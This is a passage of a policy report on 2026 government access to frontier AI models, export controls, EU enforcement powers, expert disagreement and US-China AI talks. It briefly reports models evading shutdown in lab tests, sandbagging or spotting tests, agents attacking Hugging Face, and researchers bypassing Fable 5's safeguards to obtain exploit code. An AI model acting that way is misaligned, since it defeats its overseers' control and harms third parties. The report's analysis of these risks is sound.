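The order sets a review of up to 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may come before its public release. News reports, including the Associated Press story by O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, instead counted the 30 days back from the public release. It is unclear from the text whether a foreign government body can be a trusted partner, but if the British institute is one, the order had already put American testers ahead of it.

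Ten days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off both models for everyone. On its face, the directive also covered British government testers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

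The controls rested on a technical claim that other governments had little chance to check. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those that public models already posed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it said that the US government had not given it detailed written support for the opposite one. A foreign government could have repeated part of the comparison on models already on sale if it had Amazon's report, but otherwise it had to believe either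 Anthropic or Washington.

On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. The same day OpenAI said it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

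In July CNBC reported that the US government was now using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

| American step in 2026 | What it meant for other governments | Position in early December |
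|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | American testers could have a model for up to 30 days before other partners, if the developer agreed | In force, and voluntary |
| Export controls of 12 June | Their citizens could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| Approval of early users, reported in July | Washington could keep foreign bodies off the list | No announced end; Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first |
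| Request about the British institute, reported on 24 September | British testers had to wait for an American review | Reported reversed on 11 October |

At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 9 October the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could give Washington a fuller picture of what goes wrong, but other governments will learn of an incident only if Washington, the company or a victim tells them.

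### What the companies decide

Even when Washington does not intervene, developers control much of what a government can learn. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and both signed memoranda with the British government in 2025. OpenAI's memorandum states that it is voluntary and not legally binding.

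Under such agreements, the company chooses the release date, which determines how long the testers have. It also decides which version they receive, whether its safeguards are on, and whether they can read the model's reasoning. The British institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. That was enough time to run a simulated break-in on a network the institute had already built, but it would be too short to design a new test if the model did something unexpected.

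Companies also announce some government findings themselves. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said that none of the outside testers, including those of the two governments, had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. After the June controls, it reported that researchers at the American centre agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A foreign ministry can't tell from that phrase how many attempts the researchers made or what reservations they had. The British institute publishes many of its own results, which gives other countries better evidence.

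An institute that wants access to a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass that company. There is no public evidence that the British institute has toned down a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had. Its alarming results for GPT-6.2 Astra supported OpenAI's rating of the model, so they are weaker evidence of independence than a finding that a developer had rated a model too low.

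People also move between governments and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. These hires give companies people who know how officials think.

People who have worked in the AI industry may still criticize it. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist. In October 2026, after leaving the institute, he told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

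### The case for close cooperation

Companies and governments can reasonably answer that most of this knowledge comes from close cooperation. A tester working alone may give a model the wrong tools and conclude that it is harmless. The developer's engineers can spot the mistake, explain how the safeguards work and supply a version of the model without them. In June Anthropic promised the US government early access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power.

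Cooperation has also led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said the American centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another technique, they would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen other weaknesses in OpenAI's products. The flaws would probably have gone unfixed for longer if a regulator had needed to demand documents first.

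Voluntary agreements are also quick to set up. Britain began testing models within months of founding its institute, while the EU took more than five years from first proposing its AI Act to gaining the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Models change every few months, and an institute that had waited for a law would have had little experience with them when the law passed.

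But these benefits depend on the company's willingness to help, and a legal right of access does not remove that willingness. The chemical industry helped to design inspections that the treaty then made compulsory. Anthropic wrote that rules on testing "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. A company that cooperates fully may want a law, because without one its competitors can save time by refusing to cooperate. A legal right would guarantee an institute the minimum it needs to run a test, and companies could still provide the rest voluntarily.

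### What the EU can demand

The European Union has chosen to compel developers to give it access to their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model through the developer's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It may also appoint independent experts to test the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine the company, restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market.

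Developers can show they are meeting their obligations by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to assess their most capable models for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. They must also bring in outside testers, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

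Companies helped to shape these terms. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, but model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave the developers privileged access. The first draft listed six risks that developers would have to assess, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research, which the final code omits. The drafts alone do not show whether these two were removed because of industry pressure or the experts' own judgement. The experts did need the developers' knowledge to avoid requiring impossible tests, which would have given the Commission no information.

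By early December 2026 the Commission had only begun to use its powers and had not fined any developer under them. The threat of enforcement may already have had some effect, because it gave companies a reason to sign the code and write the reports.

The AI Office probably has enough people to examine those reports, since the law requires the companies to do most of the writing. Testing several models at once would be much harder, because many of the office's staff are not technical and even the British institute needed months to build one simulated network. The Commission can hire contractors and consult a scientific panel of independent experts. Contractors can do good work, but the few firms that know how to test frontier models often work for the developers too.

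Europe's legal powers also depend on what American companies choose to sell there. The Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, so it may not have applied to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (which process images as well as text) in the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. The EU's main source of power over these companies is its market of 450 million people, which few would willingly give up for long.

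A dispute with Washington would be harder to win. If the Commission demanded a model that the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using, the developer would have to break either European or American law. It would probably obey the United States, where it has its staff, computers and headquarters. A British law on access would have protected the institute if Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, but it could not have forced Washington to permit the export.

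### What open models can reveal

Governments can reduce their dependence by studying open-weight models, whose developers publish the models' parameters, or weights. They can download such a model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can later take away their copy. They can also remove its safeguards and keep their questions secret, which matters if a test draws on classified knowledge of weapons.

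Many states can afford the hardware. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough to hold the model. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training the model. Employing people who know how to use it costs more than the server.

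The main drawback is that open models are behind the best closed ones, by four to seven months on cyber tasks according to the British institute's estimate. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, that lag would have put the best open models level with the closed models of mid-April to mid-July. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in late June, never broke into the institute's simulated company network, while GPT-6.2 Astra always did. A ministry that had tested only open models could easily have concluded that no AI model could break into such a network.

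For many negotiations, a lag of this size would do little harm. A delegation does not need the newest model to learn how much a test result depends on the number of attempts, or whether a proposed definition is workable. It can also disprove a claim that an ability is years away by finding an open model that already has it. But an ability missing from every open model may already exist in a closed one. A delegation can also learn little from open models about the safeguards a company puts around a closed model, or about what happened during the company's internal tests.

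Governments that rely on open models also depend on the companies that publish them. The most capable open models in the British tests came from Chinese developers, which could stop publishing for commercial reasons or because Beijing told them to. Governments would keep the models they had, but these would soon be out of date.

Criminals, like governments, can download open models and remove their safeguards, so an agreement on dangerous AI might well restrict the release of the most capable ones. A government without pre-deployment access would then have to weigh the security benefits of that restriction against losing the only advanced models it can examine for itself.

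## Do AI experts agree enough to guide governments?

AI experts agree on much of what current models can do, but not on what future models will do or how governments should respond. Peter Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of experts who share causal beliefs, tests of validity, values and a policy aim. AI experts share many causal beliefs and some tests of validity, but they disagree about priorities and have no common policy aim.

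### What experts believe

The risk of biological weapons shows the limits of expert agreement. Leading models now match or beat experts at tasks such as troubleshooting virology experiments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. But a novice with good advice would still have to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and spread it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the size of this risk among the questions scientists cannot yet answer with confidence.

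Experts disagree more about loss of control, the possibility that people will become unable to correct an AI system or shut it down. The UN panel found that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will obey. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field, think advanced AI could threaten human existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has called such fears "complete B.S."

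*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or only people who are already worried read them.

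Experts also differ on how fast AI will progress. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AI with general human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century.

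Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

### How they test a claim

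Most experts accept that a model has an ability if it shows it in a test that others can repeat. A successful break-in at a simulated company, for example, is hard to dispute. Experts disagree much more about evidence that a model is safe, because the model may have memorised the answers to a public test, recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Both international panels warn of these problems.

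Experts also lack a common standard for how much danger is acceptable. Companies set their own thresholds for restricting a model, and the UN panel notes that no outsider verifies them. Two experts can therefore accept the same test score and disagree about whether the model should be released. They can also disagree about what the score means outside the test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

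The ozone modellers could at least feed the same emissions into every model and compare the results. AI experts cannot compare forecasts of loss of control this way because they have no accepted model that turns a proposed rule into a probability of catastrophe.

### Values and policy aims

Experts disagree about which harms deserve attention first. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition of its report to risks from the most capable models, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the UN panel for also emphasising catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and notes that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

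These priorities affect the advice a government receives. Even if two experts agree on all the technical facts, one who mainly fears misuse might tell a developing country to support limits on open-weight models, while one who cares most about access might tell it to oppose them.

Experts disagree even more plainly about policy. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, many of them AI researchers, called on governments to agree on binding "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A month later Bengio and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. But about 70 percent of respondents in the AAAI survey opposed halting research on general AI until people could fully control it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan prefer to reform institutions and make society more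 resilient.

The researchers who campaign for red lines probably qualify as an epistemic community. They believe that advanced AI could escape human control, use similar tests to look for warning signs, and want governments to set international limits. Researchers who emphasise resilience may be forming a rival one. A government that asks experts for advice is choosing between such groups, and may not realise this if it has no experts of its own.

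People who disagree about policy can still write a joint summary of the evidence. Kapoor and Bommasani helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers.

### Two bodies that summarise the evidence

Governments have set up two international bodies to summarise what scientists know about AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
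|---|---|---|
| Origin | Britain's AI summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Appointments | Britain chose Bengio as chair, and he appoints the writers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | They may nominate candidates, but members serve as individuals |
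| Dissent | The chair decides, and advisers may have their differing views noted | "Broad consensus", with no published procedure for minority views as of July 2026 |
| Company ties | Companies review drafts, and an asterisk marks sources from industry | Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the July 2026 report contained no individual declarations |
| Publications | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026, and two short updates | Preliminary report in July 2026, with a full one due in 2027 |

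The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition of the Safety Report. If the advisers cannot agree, Bengio has the final word, and those who still object can put their views in a footnote or an appendix. This is quick, but it gives one scientist a great deal of power. The secretariat comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the research institute Bengio founded.

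The UN panel has a broader membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Secretary-General picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them, according to the Inquirer.

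The United States has distanced itself from both projects. According to Bengio, it commented on drafts of the 2026 Safety Report but declined to back the final version. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it.

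Tucker and colleagues found no such procedure in the panel's first report. They wrote that the panel had smoothed over disagreements that its mandate required it to document. Its members said only that they broadly agreed and that none had to endorse every point. A minister who reads a cautious sentence in the report cannot tell whether all 40 members were unsure or two confident groups had compromised.

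Tucker and colleagues contrast the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Governments can weaken the wording during that process, but they then find it harder to dismiss the result. Neither AI body needs such approval, which protects the scientists from political bargaining but also makes them easier for governments to ignore.

There is no public example of negotiators using findings from either body to settle a disputed clause. The Safety Report has mainly informed ministers at the AI summits, which produce voluntary declarations. The UN panel presented its preliminary report to governments in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue does not negotiate treaties, but in 2027 its co-chairs are to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for governing AI. That may be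 the panel's first chance to influence an agreed text. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it can't help governments define human involvement in a military operation.

### Scientists who meet without their governments

Chinese and Western scientists also meet unofficially, as they did during the Cold War at the Pugwash conferences. The best-known meetings on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio and Hinton, as well as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

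At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its developers or regulators.

Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai discussed how developers could show that they were respecting such limits.

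Similar ideas soon appeared in official documents. In May 2024 ministers at the AI summit in Seoul listed deception and unapproved self-replication among the abilities that could create severe risks. China did not sign their statement, but in September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework warning that AI might replicate itself, acquire resources and seek power.

The timing is weak evidence that the scientists influenced governments. Before one model was released in March 2023, researchers had tested whether it could replicate itself, so officials could have learned of the danger from those researchers or from the companies. An early draft of either document, or an official's account of who suggested the wording, would be stronger evidence.

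In 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a separate dialogue that discussed AI in military systems, and its influence is equally hard to trace. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but military leaders in both countries had their own reasons to want that rule.

The clearest link between the unofficial dialogues and official work is the people who take part in both. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio chairs that project, co-chairs the UN panel and helped found the International Dialogues. Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with him, announced the 2025 call for red lines at the UN. Ideas can move quickly between these groups. But when the same few people speak for several bodies, a foreign ministry may overestimate how many experts have reached a conclusion independently.

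### Company ties, secrets and old findings

Many of the experts who advise governments work for AI companies or used to. When the UN panel was appointed, its members included a research director at Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, although its writers decided which comments to accept.

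The Safety Report's writers depend on AI companies more for sources about models than for sources about jobs. The bibliography puts an asterisk beside a source if an AI company published it or employed more than half of its authors. Of the first 50 sources, which mostly describe particular models and how they work, 33 have an asterisk. Of the 50 sources numbered 754 to 803, which deal mainly with jobs, only three do. Outsiders can study the labour market without a company's permission, but they often need a company to tell them how it built a model.

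Excluding everyone with company ties would remove much of the knowledge that governments need, and the ozone treaty's technical panel relied on industry engineers too. But the UN panel could at least publish its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database.

Members of the UN panel can have ties to governments too. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel because it objected to the member Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but its first report did not give the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

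Unpublished evidence is a more serious problem, because choosing better members would not solve it. Both bodies summarise existing research, and the UN panel acknowledges that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Governments also keep secrets. American nuclear weapons experts have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. All 40 members of the UN panel could agree about the public evidence while a company or an intelligence agency held a result that proved them wrong.

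Findings also go out of date. According to one study that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d).

Over a year, this comes to a factor of 3.3 to 8. An annual report that was accurate when published could therefore badly understate what models can do by the time the next one comes out. This is why Bengio's team published two updates between the first and second editions of its report, and the UN panel plans to issue briefs on urgent topics.

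A test score may be obsolete within months, but some findings stay useful for longer. For example, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so a delegation discussing any model has reason to ask how the testers dealt with that problem.

### Is agreement on measurements enough?

Governments may need experts to agree only on how to measure what models do and on a few dangers that all the governments want to avoid, even if the experts disagree about the future. Seismologists from rival countries, for example, could agree on how to estimate the size of a nuclear test without agreeing on whether either government would cheat.

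In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil argues that governments can define nuclear dangers more concretely than long-term dangers from AI. Scientific disagreement would therefore make it hard for a general AI agency to set priorities, but it should matter less in narrow, well-defined areas. According to the Asia Society analysis, the United States and China will probably begin with risks that both recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may be easier to discuss than cyberattacks, because neither government wants these weapons to spread, whereas Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure.

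Experts already know enough to help governments with an agreement on advanced AI. They could define some kinds of reportable incident, draw up common tests for cyber abilities and recommend safeguards against biological misuse. If two delegations disagreed about a test result, their experts could compare the methods and perhaps repeat the test.

Even a narrow subject can divide governments whose interests conflict. Nabil cites the 2023 vote on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution was not binding and mainly stressed the need to understand the problem, but five countries opposed it and eight abstained.

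Measurements also cannot settle whether to pause AI development or limit the size of training runs, because the case for either depends on what larger models would be able to do, and testing today's models cannot establish that. The ozone negotiators also had to act on uncertain forecasts, but their forecasters at least agreed on the underlying chemistry.

A government can act before AI experts reach that level of agreement. Both panels warn that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. If a serious minority of experts thinks a catastrophe is possible, a government can reasonably pay for precautions that would cost little compared with the harm. It needs more confidence in the forecasts before it accepts a burdensome limit, and to gain that confidence it has to understand why the experts disagree as well as how many are on each side.

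## Does expert knowledge reach the people who negotiate?

The American and Chinese governments can both call on people who test frontier models, but their official accounts of their talks don't mention any. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier models lack the power to decide or negotiate, and the people with that power cannot evaluate the models.

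### Why no agency covers the whole subject

The Asia Society divides the work of governing frontier AI into five functions and finds them scattered across both governments.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | The Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Research institutes and laboratories, many of them in the CnAISDA network |
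| Security review | National Security Agency (NSA), Office of the National Cyber Director, other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, Cyberspace Administration, the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, White House science office | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department, Treasury | Foreign ministry, commerce ministry |
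| Political decision | The president and his White House staff | Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee |

Governments created most of these agencies to handle one subject each, such as trade or network security, but a single frontier model can raise questions for all of them. Private companies built the technology largely without a government programme, so no ministry developed alongside it.

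In Washington, the Commerce Department's centre knows the most about testing models, but it cannot make a company hand one over or delay a release. The NSA has classified tools and far more influence, but as a spy agency it is an awkward partner for Chinese officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead, although its job is to defend networks and frontier models raise other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The State Department has an arms control bureau, whose usual methods may not suit a product that companies sell to millions of customers.

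The Chinese government has similar problems. The Cyberspace Administration requires a security assessment before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, which gives it power over releases, but much of its work concerns what people may say online. The foreign ministry represents China abroad and relies on outside experts, particularly at Tsinghua University. It has neither the staff to assess a model nor the rank to give orders to the police, the army or the state planners. The laboratories that test models have no authority to set national security priorities.

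Politics can widen the gap between experts and negotiators. The Asia Society reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, the new head of the American centre, in April because he had worked for Anthropic. That job presumably also helped qualify him to judge the company's models. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office.

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June may be another example. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the model's safeguards. If that is true, the officials who imposed the controls either did not ask the testers or did not follow their advice.

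But governments have negotiated successfully without putting all five functions in one place. In the ozone talks, for example, the American delegation drew on experts from several agencies. Combining functions can even do harm, as the dispute over verifying a nuclear test ban showed. More seriously, neither government has anyone whose recognised job is to bring the testers' findings to the negotiators. The Asia Society similarly says that Washington still hasn't decided who should ask for a review of a new model.

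The two systems are also poorly matched. An American official who wants to compare testing methods can send people from one government centre, while China's counterpart is a network that does no testing itself. One member of that network, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025. American officials have had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, but people in Washington can easily take this argument for an attempt to obtain American technology.

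### Why the Geneva talks led nowhere

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the US delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. Neither side put its arms control officials in charge.

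No second round followed. According to the Asia Society, the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI was still the statement on nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. After the change of administration, the Geneva channel lapsed and the State Department's envoy position disappeared. The Asia Society argues that this happened primarily because generalists had staffed the channel, rather than institutions with technical ability and authority over frontier models.

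This is hard to prove from a single case. The delegations were also less generalist than the claim suggests, because they included officials from the US Commerce Department and from China's science and industry ministries. Few specialists were available anyway, since the American institute had appointed its first director only three months earlier and China did not set up its network until the following year.

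The channel ended because the administration changed, but it had already been idle for the eight months before Trump took office. Mutual distrust probably explains more of that idle period. In Geneva the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Engineers on either side could not have resolved a dispute over export controls. The Asia Society accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and that American agencies lose many of their leaders whenever a new president takes over.

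Some evidence does support its argument. The American testing institute survived the same change of administration, with a new name and a narrower purpose, while the envoy's office did not. The seismologists who designed the test ban's monitoring system kept meeting for two decades under many governments. They had work to do between sessions because each trial of the data exchange produced problems for them to solve in the next. The Geneva delegates had no such shared project, so a new administration lost little by letting the channel lapse.

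More experts would probably have given the negotiators something to discuss, but they could not have made either government want to continue. Expertise was also not enough in 1958, when nuclear experts agreed on a monitoring network that their governments never built.

### The new dialogue moves into the trade talks

Trump and Xi revived the idea of official talks on AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced a dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US government had issued no matching statement by the time the Asia Society published its analysis. The Asia Society suggested watching which department each government put in charge of the dialogue, because the choice would show what kind of problem it thought AI was. Diplomats, arms controllers and technology officials were all plausible choices.

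Both governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and He led the two sides, the ministry said in a statement carried by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

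Bessent and He Lifeng both have direct access to their presidents, so this channel has more political weight than the one in Geneva, but no more visible expertise. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and the Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted a role. He Lifeng is responsible for finance and trade. Either side could also trade away a safety measure for a tariff cut, or suspend the AI talks over a dispute about soya beans.

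After the New York meeting, Bessent said he wanted the two governments to reach a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape human control and attacks by non-state groups. Now Finance, a Hong Kong news service, reported that he also blamed OpenAI's management for an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An incident like this would test the proposed alert channel, because Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing that an American company's agents had broken into another company's systems, and whether it must do so before anyone knew how far they had spread.

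At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi approved both the dialogue and the channel. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also differed slightly on when the next exchange would take place. The White House said "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November", according to the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

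The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same Associated Press story, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable. Neither government, however, has said who will handle those contacts on AI.

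### Did the November round take place?

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that by October officials were discussing whether cooperation on AI could come out of the leaders' next meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Exchanging test methods requires people who run tests, so the absence of CAISI or a Chinese laboratory would first become a practical problem here.

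Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). China's official account, Yang and Wang's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026, in Chinese), published by the state news agency Xinhua, includes one sentence of Xi's remarks on AI. He called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account does not mention a round of the AI dialogue.

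It does name four senior Chinese officials who attended, including He Lifeng and Cai Qi. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and, according to the Asia Society, also oversees the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Wallstreetcn's report (2026) shows that Cai had also attended the White House talks in September. The regulator's warnings about AI can therefore reach someone who sits beside Xi in these meetings. Neither list includes a technical body, but both end with "and others", so specialists may have attended.

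It is unclear whether a separate AI round took place in November. On 24 November, an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, published by Caixin under a Chinese title about what the dialogue should discuss next (2026), still described the round as due that month. No official statement has confirmed that it happened or that the governments postponed it. By contrast, news reports gave the date of the new trade council's first meeting, 13 November. The lack of confirmation doesn't rule out an AI round, since the Chinese commerce ministry described the New York talks as an AI dialogue only several days after they had ended.

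Several other basic facts are not public:

- who sits on either delegation below the level of Bessent and He;
- whether CAISI, a Chinese testing laboratory or any AI company has taken part;
- which office in each capital would receive an alert, and what it would do next;
- any agreed text on testing methods or minimum guardrails.

The Asia Society had suggested treating the presence of Zeng Yi, an AI safety scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as a sign of how seriously Beijing took the technical side. The official accounts don't name him either.

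The most specific result from Shenzhen was the understanding on military AI, and even this has at least two versions. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. Later in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. Firing one this way might break the first version, but it would hardly count as a major operation under the second. A delegation with a weapons engineer would want to know which version it was accepting.

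China's account of the meeting contains neither version, only Xi's general sentence about human control. Such accounts leave out a great deal, so the omission does not show that Xi rejected the rule, but the public knows the terms only from one American official. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

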